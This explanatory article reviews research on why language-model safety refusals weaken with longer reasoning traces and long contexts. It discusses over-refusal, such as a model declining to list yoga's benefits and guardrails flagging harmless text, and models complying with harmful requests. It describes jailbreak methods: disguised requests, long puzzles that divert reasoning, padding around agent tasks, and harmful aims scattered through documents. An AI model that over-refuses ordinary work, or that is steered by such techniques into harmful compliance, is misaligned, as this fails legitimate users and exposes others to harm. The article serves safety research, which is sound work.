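# Why safety refusals weaken as reasoning traces and contexts grow longer

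## How a model reads a request and refuses it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a poisoning or a fraud. A model that declines a harmful request in a one-sentence prompt may fulfil the same request when it is surrounded by thousands of words of other text, or when the model first writes out a long stretch of reasoning. However, some models refuse more as the text grows, and reasoning about a harmful request often helps a model refuse it.

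Refusals are one of several safeguards. In its September 2026 description of its work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists separate safety classifiers and later detection of misuse alongside the refusals trained into the model. A separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe is called a guardrail. Guardrails also have to process long texts, and they have their own problems with length.

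### Tokens, layers and attention

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is everything it can read when it produces the next token, including instructions, conversation, documents and its own output so far. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model in turn adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its values at a given token and layer are that token's activations at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

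Information moves from one token to another only through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out the standard design in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of each token *j* that *i* can see, and turns the results into weights:

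$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and the function that turns scores into weights is called softmax. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and writes the sum into the residual stream of token *i*. The weights are all positive and sum to one over the tokens up to and including *i*. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out, a head therefore cannot lower all its weights at once, and lowering the weight on one token raises the weight on others.

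A longer context could reduce the share of attention that a harmful request receives. If the request takes up 100 tokens of a 500-token context and a head gives every token the same score, the request gets 20% of that head's attention. In a 10,000-token context, it gets 1%. If the head instead scores the request's tokens 3 points above the rest, the same increase in length reduces the request's share from about 83% to about 17%. A real model has many heads, and some may score the request much higher than that, so this arithmetic alone doesn't show how length affects refusal.

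The sum in the formula stops at *i* because the model masks later tokens. Text placed after a request therefore cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out for suffixes. Such text can change only the activations after the request, including those where the answer begins. Text placed before the request can change the activations both at the request and after it.

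### How developers train refusal

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a model can continue documents but has no particular habit of refusing. Developers add that habit in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In preference training, they show it two answers to the same request and train it to favour the better one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a typical way to build such pairs. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and if the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe reply, the refusal becomes the preferred answer. Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed pairs with answers the model generates during training. A scorer rates these answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a small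 model, Qwen3-4B, on harmful prompts, both with and without reasoning.

A model can learn to refuse from very little data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that safety datasets for reasoning models have shrunk from 40,000 examples to about 1,000, and that fine-tuning on just ten examples was nearly as effective as using 1,000, or more effective. The paper calls this safety "surface-level", and other researchers suspect that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

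The texts in this training are also mostly short, at least in published recipes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that long-context data made up only 0.1% of Meta's supervised fine-tuning mix for Llama 3, and that preference training used only short contexts. The long examples covered question answering, summaries and code, so they probably taught the model little about refusing. The Allen Institute for AI's recipe for its small OLMo 2 model cuts preference-training sequences at 2,048 tokens, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). Both are open models, and the newest closed models may well differ.

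### What a reasoning model adds

An ordinary chat model starts its answer straight after the prompt, so whatever leads it to refuse has to be in place by then. A reasoning model first writes itself a reasoning trace, often called the chain of thought. A marker closes the trace, and the answer follows. The model writes both the trace and the answer one token at a time, and the whole trace is part of its context when it starts the answer.

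Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a reasoning model's refusal could form at the start of the trace, anywhere within it, or at the transition from trace to answer. The start of the answer seems to matter even without a trace. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures how strongly the layers write refusal-related information into the residual stream, and finds an increase at the first token of the answer whether reasoning is on or off.

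Reasoning models also differ in how much safety training they have had, which makes them harder to compare. Of the four open models that Yamaguchi and colleagues study, only GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. The two small DeepSeek models learned by imitating about 800,000 outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and their developer documents no safety training for the small models themselves. If such a model complies after a long trace, the length of the trace is only one possible cause, and limited safety training is another.

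### The refusal direction and the probe

Researchers have two common ways of looking for refusal inside a model, before any answer appears. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

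$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at token position *i* and layer *l* when the model reads instruction *t*. This yields one candidate for each position and layer, and Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate with the most reliable effect on refusal.

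Changing this direction changes whether a model refuses. That evidence matters because a difference between averages could reflect any difference between the two sets of instructions, such as their subject matter. In 13 open models, removing the direction from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds the same tendency when it adds such directions to newer models, strongly in the Llama family and more weakly in Gemma. A single direction is probably too simple an explanation, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal, and Yamaguchi and colleagues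 get less reliable effects in reasoning models.

The other tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, use logistic regression on the activation $h_j$ at a single token *j*:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h_j)=\sigma(w^{\top}h_j+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the output is close to 1 for refusals and close to 0 for ordinary replies. Trained on 256 examples, the probe exceeded 95% accuracy on held-out cases. Yin and colleagues then applied it to every token of a reasoning trace to plot how the refusal score changes along the trace.

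A token's refusal signal is either the probe's output or how closely the token's activation aligns with the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, measures this alignment by cosine similarity at or near the end of the prompt. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to everyday questions, so a high value in the middle of a trace may mean that the topic is harmful rather than that the model is about to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reduces this problem by comparing refused and answered prompts from a single dataset.

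### Four things that "longer" can mean

Studies of length and safety vary at least four quantities. The total length is the number of tokens in the context. The harmful share is the fraction of those tokens that are in the harmful text. The distance is the number of tokens between the harmful text and the start of the answer. The trace length is the number of tokens the model writes for itself before answering. The table lists these quantities for a harmful request of 100 tokens. Padding is harmless text added to lengthen the context, and the trace in the last row does not repeat the request.

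| Set-up | Total length | Harmful share | Distance to answer | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9,900 tokens of padding before it | 10,000 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 9,900 tokens of padding after it | 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 0 |
| Request repeated 100 times | 10,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Request, then a 9,900-token trace | 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Padding after the request and a long trace have the same values for the first three numbers, but differ in who wrote the text and what it is about. In a trace, the model can discuss the request, argue for or against answering it, or quote it again, which raises the harmful share. Comparing only short traces with long ones cannot separate these effects.

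Better designs hold some of the quantities constant. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, test guardrails on unsafe passages surrounded by Wikipedia text, and then on the same passages repeated to reach the same length. Total length grows in both cases, but the harmful share falls only in the first. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, place padding either before or after a task, which changes the distance but not the length or the harmful share. Because of the masking, it also changes what the model has read by the time it reaches the task. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, run the same models with reasoning off and with reasoning capped at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, though the actual traces may be shorter.

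### Counting refusals and failures

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Arditi and colleagues measure it crudely by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A reply can contain an apology and still be harmful, so they also use a guardrail to judge its content. A change in style could also alter the phrase count without any change in safety. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares four models with reasoning on and off and finds that its main measure of non-compliance moves by at most 1.5 percentage points. But with reasoning on, one of the models, Qwen3-32B, gave bare refusals half as often and ethical explanations more often.

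The harmful compliance rate, which papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Yin and colleagues treat it as the complement of the refusal rate and exclude ambiguous answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues use StrongREJECT, an evaluator that grades only the answer, not the trace, from 0 to 1 by whether it refuses and by how specific and convincing it is. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, score the answer alone. They also separately count a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer gives real help, since a polite refusal can follow a trace that already contains the harmful material. They report how often the model produced an answer as well. A model that never reaches an answer has not refused, and long traces make that outcome more likely under a token limit.

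The usual measure for guardrails is unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts they flag. A guardrail that flagged everything would score perfectly, so Chen and colleagues also report the share of safe texts that guardrails let through. Chat models need a similar check for over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. *Olmo 3* (2025) averages refusal of harmful prompts and compliance with benign ones into a single score for one of its benchmarks. Anthropic reports the two separately in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

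Long contexts can also make safety results misleading because they can make a model worse at everything. Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on a benchmark that grades how much of a harmful task the agent completes. With padding after the task, Grok 4 Fast's harm score collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks also collapsed, reaching zero at 200,000 tokens. Its refusal rate fell over the same range. The results on harmless tasks at the same lengths show that the agent had mostly stopped working. Without them, the drop in harm score could be mistaken for improved safety, or the drop in refusals for increased danger.

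Refusals can also overstate how well safety training is working. GPT-4.1-nano refused more at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmless tasks had halved by then, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused the extra refusals. An agent may also refuse only after carrying out the first steps of a task, so the benchmark records both a refusal and some harm. A guardrail that breaks down gets a lower score instead, because Chen and colleagues count any output they cannot parse as wrong. At about 32,000 words, they could not parse some 40% of the outputs of one guardrail, WildGuard-7B.

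## What longer reasoning does to refusal

Studies disagree about whether a longer reasoning trace weakens refusal, partly because most ways of varying the trace's length also change something else. A user can switch reasoning on, raise an effort setting, or ask for more steps in the prompt. A researcher who runs the model can also cut off or extend the trace at a chosen number of tokens.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the sharpest declines in refusal. Its pilot experiment gave s1-32B, an open research model, 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The model fulfilled 27% of them with its reasoning trace cut to a short placeholder, 51% with a trace of natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long step-by-step reasoning.

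These differences are too large to be chance, but the prompt also changed for the last increase. Asking for many careful steps may focus the reasoning on planning an answer instead of on whether to give one, or it may simply make the model more likely to follow instructions. A control prompt with instructions to reason at the same length about whether to answer would have helped distinguish these explanations. The model also fulfilled half of these undisguised requests at its natural trace length, so its refusals were already weak.

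### Switching reasoning on

Models with stronger refusals behave differently. The 2026 study by Wu, Xiong and colleagues compared refusal rates with reasoning off and with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, using harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Every model refused more than 99.6% of the plain requests in both modes. Differences appeared when the researchers disguised the requests with three published attack methods. The table gives the refusal rates in percent. DeepSeek-V3 answers without reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 reasons, so the last two columns compare separate models.

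| Disguise | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | GLM-4.6, off | GLM-4.6, on | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 92.3 | 57.4 | 95.2 | 70.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| PAP | 85.6 | 73.1 | 90.4 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4 | 40.0 | 58.1 | 39.6 | 36.0 | 28.5 |

Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6 refused less with reasoning on in all six comparisons, by 6 to 35 points. Refusal rates for the DeepSeek pair hardly differed on two of the three disguises. With FlipAttack, the pair had almost no refusals even without reasoning.

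Refusals may decline partly because reasoning helps a model understand disguised requests, which it must do before it can fulfil them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, saw a similar pattern when they attacked OpenAI's o1 models on mathematical tasks. Some attacks failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because it could not follow the attacker's instructions. The attacks succeeded more often as reasoning increased, then stopped working as it increased further. Qwen3-8B may likewise have refused some disguised requests because it did not understand them.

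Wu, Xiong and colleagues also prompted models to reason step by step, much as in the s1-32B pilot. The models still refused at least 98% of plain requests. When requests were disguised with FlipAttack, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell to 29%, but Llama-2-7B still refused all of them. A prompt that lengthens reasoning therefore doesn't undo refusal in every model, even when the request is disguised.

The same paper is best known for a measure called the alignment loss rate, which rises as models reason more. This measure has nothing to do with refusal. It is the fraction of a model's accuracy on mathematics and logic problems that disappears when the researchers add irrelevant text to a problem or wrap it in a nested scenario:

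$$\text{ALR}(L)=\frac{A(L)-A'(L)}{A(L)}$$

Here $A(L)$ is the accuracy on the original problems with reasoning capped at $L$ tokens, and $A'(L)$ is the accuracy on the altered ones. For Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics in nested scenarios, the loss rate rose from 9.2% without reasoning to 33.1% with a cap of 4,096 tokens. It rose because accuracy improved more on the original problems, from 31.7% to 49.2%, than on the altered ones, from 28.8% to 32.9%. In all of the paper's comparisons of this kind, models solved more of the altered problems with the larger cap than with no reasoning. This hardly looks like a collapse of alignment, and it is weak evidence about safety.

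Many of these studies use Qwen3 models because users can switch reasoning on and off without changing the model, but the results are still inconsistent. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and found more harmful answers with reasoning on at every size. The rate rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning raised risk in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but lowered it in the mid-sized ones, which also refused more. The choice of prompts and judges probably matters as much here as model size.

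Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, tested nine models with four attack methods and mostly found higher compliance with harmful requests when reasoning was on. Under the most effective attack, Qwen3-8B's compliance rate on AdvBench rose from 22.9% to 40.2%. Some rates fell, including Qwen3-1.7B's, which dropped from 75.6% to 55.2% under a different attack. Some of the largest gaps are between models that were trained differently. Under one attack, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied 0.2% of the time, compared with 39.0% for the DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. The small DeepSeek models have no documented safety training, which could account for most of that gap.

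Yang also found that harmful answers tended to follow longer traces. Longer traces could cause compliance, or compliance could cause longer traces, since a model may use the trace to plan a long answer but needs little planning to refuse. In the second case, shortening the trace would not necessarily bring back the refusal.

Results for newer models conflict. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that switching reasoning on changed non-compliance by at most 1.5 points in a comparison that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. But *PowerBench* (2026) found a clear fall in refusals across eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used 576 requests related to shifts of power and 192 control requests. The odds of refusal fell to 0.31 times their value with reasoning off at the first effort level tested, and to 0.21 times at the next. A model that refused half of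 the requests without reasoning would therefore refuse about 24% at the first level and 17% at the next.

The uncertainty around the first figure is wide, from 0.11 to 0.88, so the size of the effect is unclear. It's also unclear whether the fall in refusals is bad, because models shouldn't always decline requests that would shift power from one party to another, and some of the lost refusals may have been over-refusals. The result does show that current models can still refuse substantially less when they reason.

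### Setting the number of tokens

Comparing reasoning on with reasoning off doesn't show whether 10,000 tokens of reasoning are worse for refusal than 1,000. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the effect of length by fixing the trace at budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a trace reached its budget, they closed it and prompted the model for its final answer. If the model tried to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

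The tests used open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a benchmark that covers 45 kinds of unsafe request. Refusal rates barely changed with the token budget; Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests across the whole range, although the largest budget was 160 times the smallest. This is the most direct test of trace length among these studies, and it found no significant loss of refusal in the final answers. However, the method is limited because a model that has already reached a decision may fill the extra tokens with repetition, which might affect it less than new reasoning would.

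The picture changed when Wu, Xiang and colleagues judged the trace instead of the answer. On that measure, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. They point out that some decline is to be expected from probability alone. If each token carries at least a chance $p$ of being harmful, whatever came before it, then the chance that a trace of $L$ tokens contains a harmful one is at least

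$$1-(1-p)^L$$

The same calculation works for longer stretches of text. Suppose each stretch of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of containing something harmful, independently of the others. A 16,000-token trace would then have an 80% chance of containing harmful material, even though the model would be no more willing to help at the end than at the beginning. The higher chance matters for products that show the trace to users, but it doesn't mean that refusals weaken with length.

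*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested much shorter traces. It capped reasoning in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model at 1,024 tokens, then lowered the cap in steps, and finally switched reasoning off. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, compliance with harmful requests fell almost steadily as the cap came down and was lowest with no reasoning. On WildJailbreak, harmful compliance stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and then dropped sharply.

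The WildJailbreak result suggests that, for disguised requests, having a trace matters more than its length. That would also fit the flat refusal rates that Wu, Xiang and colleagues found above 100 tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) supports this reading, finding that the model's internal state already strongly encodes the choice between refusing and complying at the beginning of the trace. The steady change on StrongREJECT fits less well. Both studies of token limits included DeepSeek-R1 models, so the choice of models is unlikely to fully explain the mismatch.

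### Effort settings

Commercial models usually offer effort levels instead of token budgets. Tests of these levels provide the strongest evidence that more reasoning can help a model refuse. In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) divided harmful requests into fragments that looked incomplete on their own, scattered them through a document, and asked a neutral question that required the model to combine them. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b gave a safe response 27.0% of the time at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

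Higher effort also makes a model better at assembling the fragments, which on its own should have increased harmful compliance. Fu and colleagues found, however, that with more effort the model more often stated the reconstructed intent in its trace and then refused. The benefit grew with document length, from 20 points with no surrounding text to 51 points at 64,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it received the highest harm score, so a "safe" response was not always a refusal.

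The traces in this experiment were short, averaging about 50 tokens at low effort, 220 at medium and 599 at high. Most of the improvement came from the first 170 extra tokens, and the next 379 added only 16 points. The experiment shows that a few hundred tokens of reasoning can be much better than a few dozen, but not what happens after many thousands.

A year earlier, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI had found that longer reasoning could help models resist attacks. They had o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against any particular attack. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text, attacks usually stopped working once the model reasoned for long enough. Longer reasoning also made the models safer on a test that combined 60 questions violating OpenAI's policies with 35 known attacks and scored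 the worst tenth of the answers to each question.

They also asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers counted how many attempts they needed for each success. The researchers then tried successful prompts from each level on the others.

| Requested level of reasoning | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
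|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of transferred attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The model was easiest to attack at the lowest level and hardest at the highest, but the middle levels differed little, and attacks still worked at every level. The testers did not know the level, so they could not have deliberately tried harder at some levels than at others. This makes the result more convincing than most comparisons in this area.

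More reasoning gave little protection when an attacking program could keep rewriting a harmful question. At every level of reasoning, the program needed only a few attempts to find a version that worked. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous policies and to the grader. They say rewriting often removed any clear harmful intent, so the model could answer without breaking its rules, but the grader still counted the answer as a failure. This explanation may be right for many cases, but it also means these requests cannot show whether reasoning strengthens refusal.

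However, at every reasoning effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, but hard or confusing inputs could also have caused both the long traces and the failures. Either way, a model can be safer on average at a higher effort setting and still be less safe when it reasons for unusually long.

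An effort setting also doesn't fix the number of reasoning tokens. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini at three settings on 50 HarmBench requests, using an attack that gives the model a long puzzle to solve. It complied with 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. With such a small sample, each percentage is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so higher effort may modestly reduce compliance, modestly increase it or have no effect. The results do rule out an improvement as large as the one in GPT-oss-120b, at least under this attack.

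Zhao and colleagues note that OpenAI describes the setting as controlling how many reasoning tokens the model generates but doesn't specify how closely. Other developers define their levels differently. In *PowerBench*, the first level tested was "low" for most models but "high" for GLM-5.2, which has no lower level. Results by effort level are therefore hard to compare across models unless researchers also report token counts.

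### When the model is a detector

Guardrails can reason too, and their traces are about the safety of the text they are checking. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) compared such guardrails with reasoning on and off. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe text, and reasoning raised its average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But with reasoning on, the model also flagged 15.3% of safe texts, far too many for a service that handles millions of harmless requests.

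A company can reduce these false alarms by raising the detector's threshold for flagging a text. When Chegini and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1% of safe texts were flagged, the share of unsafe texts caught was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Three models built for reasoning showed the same pattern. QwQ-32B, for example, caught 31.7% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 8.1% with it.

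Reasoning made the detectors too confident in their mistakes. The researchers stopped the trace after each token and measured the probability that the detector would call the text unsafe. For a harmless request for a script of a short video about making money with AI tools, the probability started at 9% and rose to 99% as the trace went on to mention scams and vulnerable people. The average over many false alarms showed the same upward trend. When false alarms receive the same score as genuine threats, no threshold can separate them.

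These traces were only about 100 tokens long, so the result is more about whether a model reasons than how long it reasons. Reasoning raised average accuracy but lowered recall at a low false-alarm rate, so whether it helped depends on the measure. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of both.

### What the model reasons about

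These results may be compatible if reasoning about a request helps a model refuse it, while reasoning about something else makes refusal less likely. GPT-oss-120b fits the first part of this explanation because it identified the harmful intent in its trace and then refused. The evidence for the second part comes mostly from attacks. Zhao and colleagues combined harmful requests with long harmless puzzles, and four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, fulfilled 94% to 100% of the requests. Three earlier attacks had succeeded 5% to 69% of the time on the same models. Zaremba and colleagues also describe attacks that made a model direct its reasoning to tasks unrelated to its policies.

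Besides lengthening the trace, the puzzle attack embedded the request in the puzzle, and an automated system revised each prompt in response to the model's refusals and the length of its reasoning. Such a process keeps any change that works, including a better disguise for the request. The high success rates therefore show that these models were vulnerable to this kind of prompt, but not how much of the vulnerability came from the unrelated reasoning. Separately, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal inside an open model weakened as the puzzle reasoning grew longer.

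The first half of the idea is too simple, because a reasoning trace can be entirely about a request without ever considering whether the model should fulfil it. Qwen3-8B presumably reasoned about the disguised requests, at least to work out what they meant, and it refused fewer of them as a result. The models in *PowerBench* also refused less, even though they had no puzzle to distract them.

Yang provides some evidence that this distinction matters. By default, the Qwen3 models wrote almost no traces containing an explicit safety check. When Yang started the trace with a sentence that committed the model to checking the request and refusing at once if it was unsafe, the share of traces with an explicit check rose to 69%. For Qwen3-8B on AdvBench, harmful compliance under the most effective attack fell from 40.2% to zero. Reasoning was on in both cases, so its content must have made the difference.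 The comparison isn't perfect, because the added sentence also told the model to refuse, and counting fixed phrases misses checks worded differently.

Longer reasoning appears to help when the model uses it to apply a clear rule. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that when the prompt told QwQ-32B to ignore any other instructions in a document, it did so about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. In the same experiment, the refusal rate for harmful requests, where the prompt gave no such rule, stayed flat. The o1 results show a similar difference between clear rules and ambiguous policies.

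Models may know safety rules from training even when the prompt doesn't state them. Zaremba and colleagues relied on the o1 models' knowledge of OpenAI's policies from safety training, and one of the traces they print begins by aiming for a policy-compliant answer. OpenAI also trained the smaller GPT-oss model explicitly to reason about safety policies. The clearest benefits of longer reasoning for harmful requests come from this one developer's models, while small open models without comparable training often gain nothing or do worse. The difference in training could explain much of the disagreement between studies, though they also differ in their requests and attacks.

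Similarly, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning protects a model only if its training already lets it follow instructions on the kind of input the attacker has altered. Longer reasoning about manipulated images helped a vision model built on GPT-oss-20B only a little, but it helped considerably more after they trained the model's image encoder to resist such manipulation. The task was image recognition, so the result is only an analogy for refusal.

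None of these experiments varies the trace's length and subject separately while scoring the final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues changed the length but let the model choose the content, and Yang controlled only the content. A direct test would pair the same harmful request with short and long traces, some assessing the request and others about an unrelated problem. It would also need models with and without training in safety reasoning, since the two groups seem to use the extra tokens differently.

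## What longer inputs do to refusal

Most of the text in a long context usually comes from pasted documents, long conversations and the output of software tools, rather than from the model's own reasoning. When harmless text merely adds length, some models refuse less, some refuse more and some barely change. Text that relates to the harmful request, or that contains examples of compliance, lowers refusal more consistently.

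### Padding around an agent's task

Hadeliya and colleagues tested the effect of input length by adding text to agent tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark whose public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. Simulated tools replace real ones such as web search, so the agents can't cause real harm. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. All the models could solve these versions without padding, so failures at greater lengths should come from the added text.

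The added text was between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens long and came before or after the task. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook material on the task's subject, or a list of other tasks (some harmful) with an instruction to ignore them. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusal rate without padding | Refusal rate with the longest padding | Score on harmless tasks |
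|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 5% | about 40% | halves, from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 80% | about 10% or 40% | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | mostly 10–20% | higher near the model's length limit | falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | very high | still very high | stable to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the results section gives it as half its starting value, or about 40%. Neither figure is very useful as evidence about safety, because the agent had stopped working by then. The changes at shorter lengths are more informative. Grok's refusal rate began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, but its performance on harmless tasks broke down only after about 50,000. Between those lengths, the padding seems to have weakened refusal while the agent could still do harmless tasks.

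GPT-4.1-nano is harder to interpret, since it lost ability and also refused more. A rough calculation helps to separate the two. Let $w(L)$ be the share of harmful tasks the agent is willing to carry out with $L$ tokens of padding, and $B(L)$ its score on harmless tasks. If harmful and harmless tasks are about equally hard, the harm score should be roughly

$$H(L)\approx w(L)\,B(L)$$

At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's harmless score had fallen to half its earlier value and its harm score to a third. Its willingness must therefore have fallen to about two-thirds of its earlier value. The refusal rates give a figure close to this, since a rise from 5% to 40% cuts the share of tasks attempted from 95% to 60%, which is 63% of the original. Lost ability and extra refusals together explain the fall in the harm score.

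The calculation doesn't show why the agent refused. A confused agent might reply that it can't complete the task, and the judge, again GPT-4.1-nano, might count that as a refusal. But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's ability declined further between 200,000 and 800,000 tokens of padding, yet it refused less often.

DeepSeek-V3.1 kept most of its ability, and its refusal rate dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens before rising near the model's limit. With only 44 tasks, a small dip could be chance. Grok was therefore the only one of the four models that clearly refused less as padding grew, and it also broke down most completely. Hadeliya and colleagues reached the models through different commercial services, so filters run by those services could account for some of the differences.

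With longer padding, a larger share of refusals came after the agent had used at least one tool, especially for Grok.

The kind of padding and its placement also mattered, although these comparisons use harm scores instead of refusal rates. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful work when the padding was fiction and the least when it was other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok performed better with padding before the task than after it, possibly because they then had less text to look back across. A higher harm score may mostly mean that the agent still worked, so the results don't show that fiction is the most dangerous kind of padding.

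### Harmful requests inside long documents

A model has to find a harmful request in a long document before it can refuse it. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on this problem in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, an expanded version of their study of effort settings. They used 100 AdvBench requests, added text from books to reach 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, and ended every context with the same neutral question. In one condition, the text contained the harmful request word for word, while in three others the model had to infer the same aim from scattered information. As before, they counted any response short of full compliance as safe.

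When the prompt stated the request in full, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. When the models had to infer the aim, the share fell from 52% to 60% with no added text, depending on the kind of inference, to between 40% and 45% at 64,000 tokens. The table gives the percentages for several models, with the three kinds of inference averaged.

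| Model | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 95 | 55 | 43 | 42 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |

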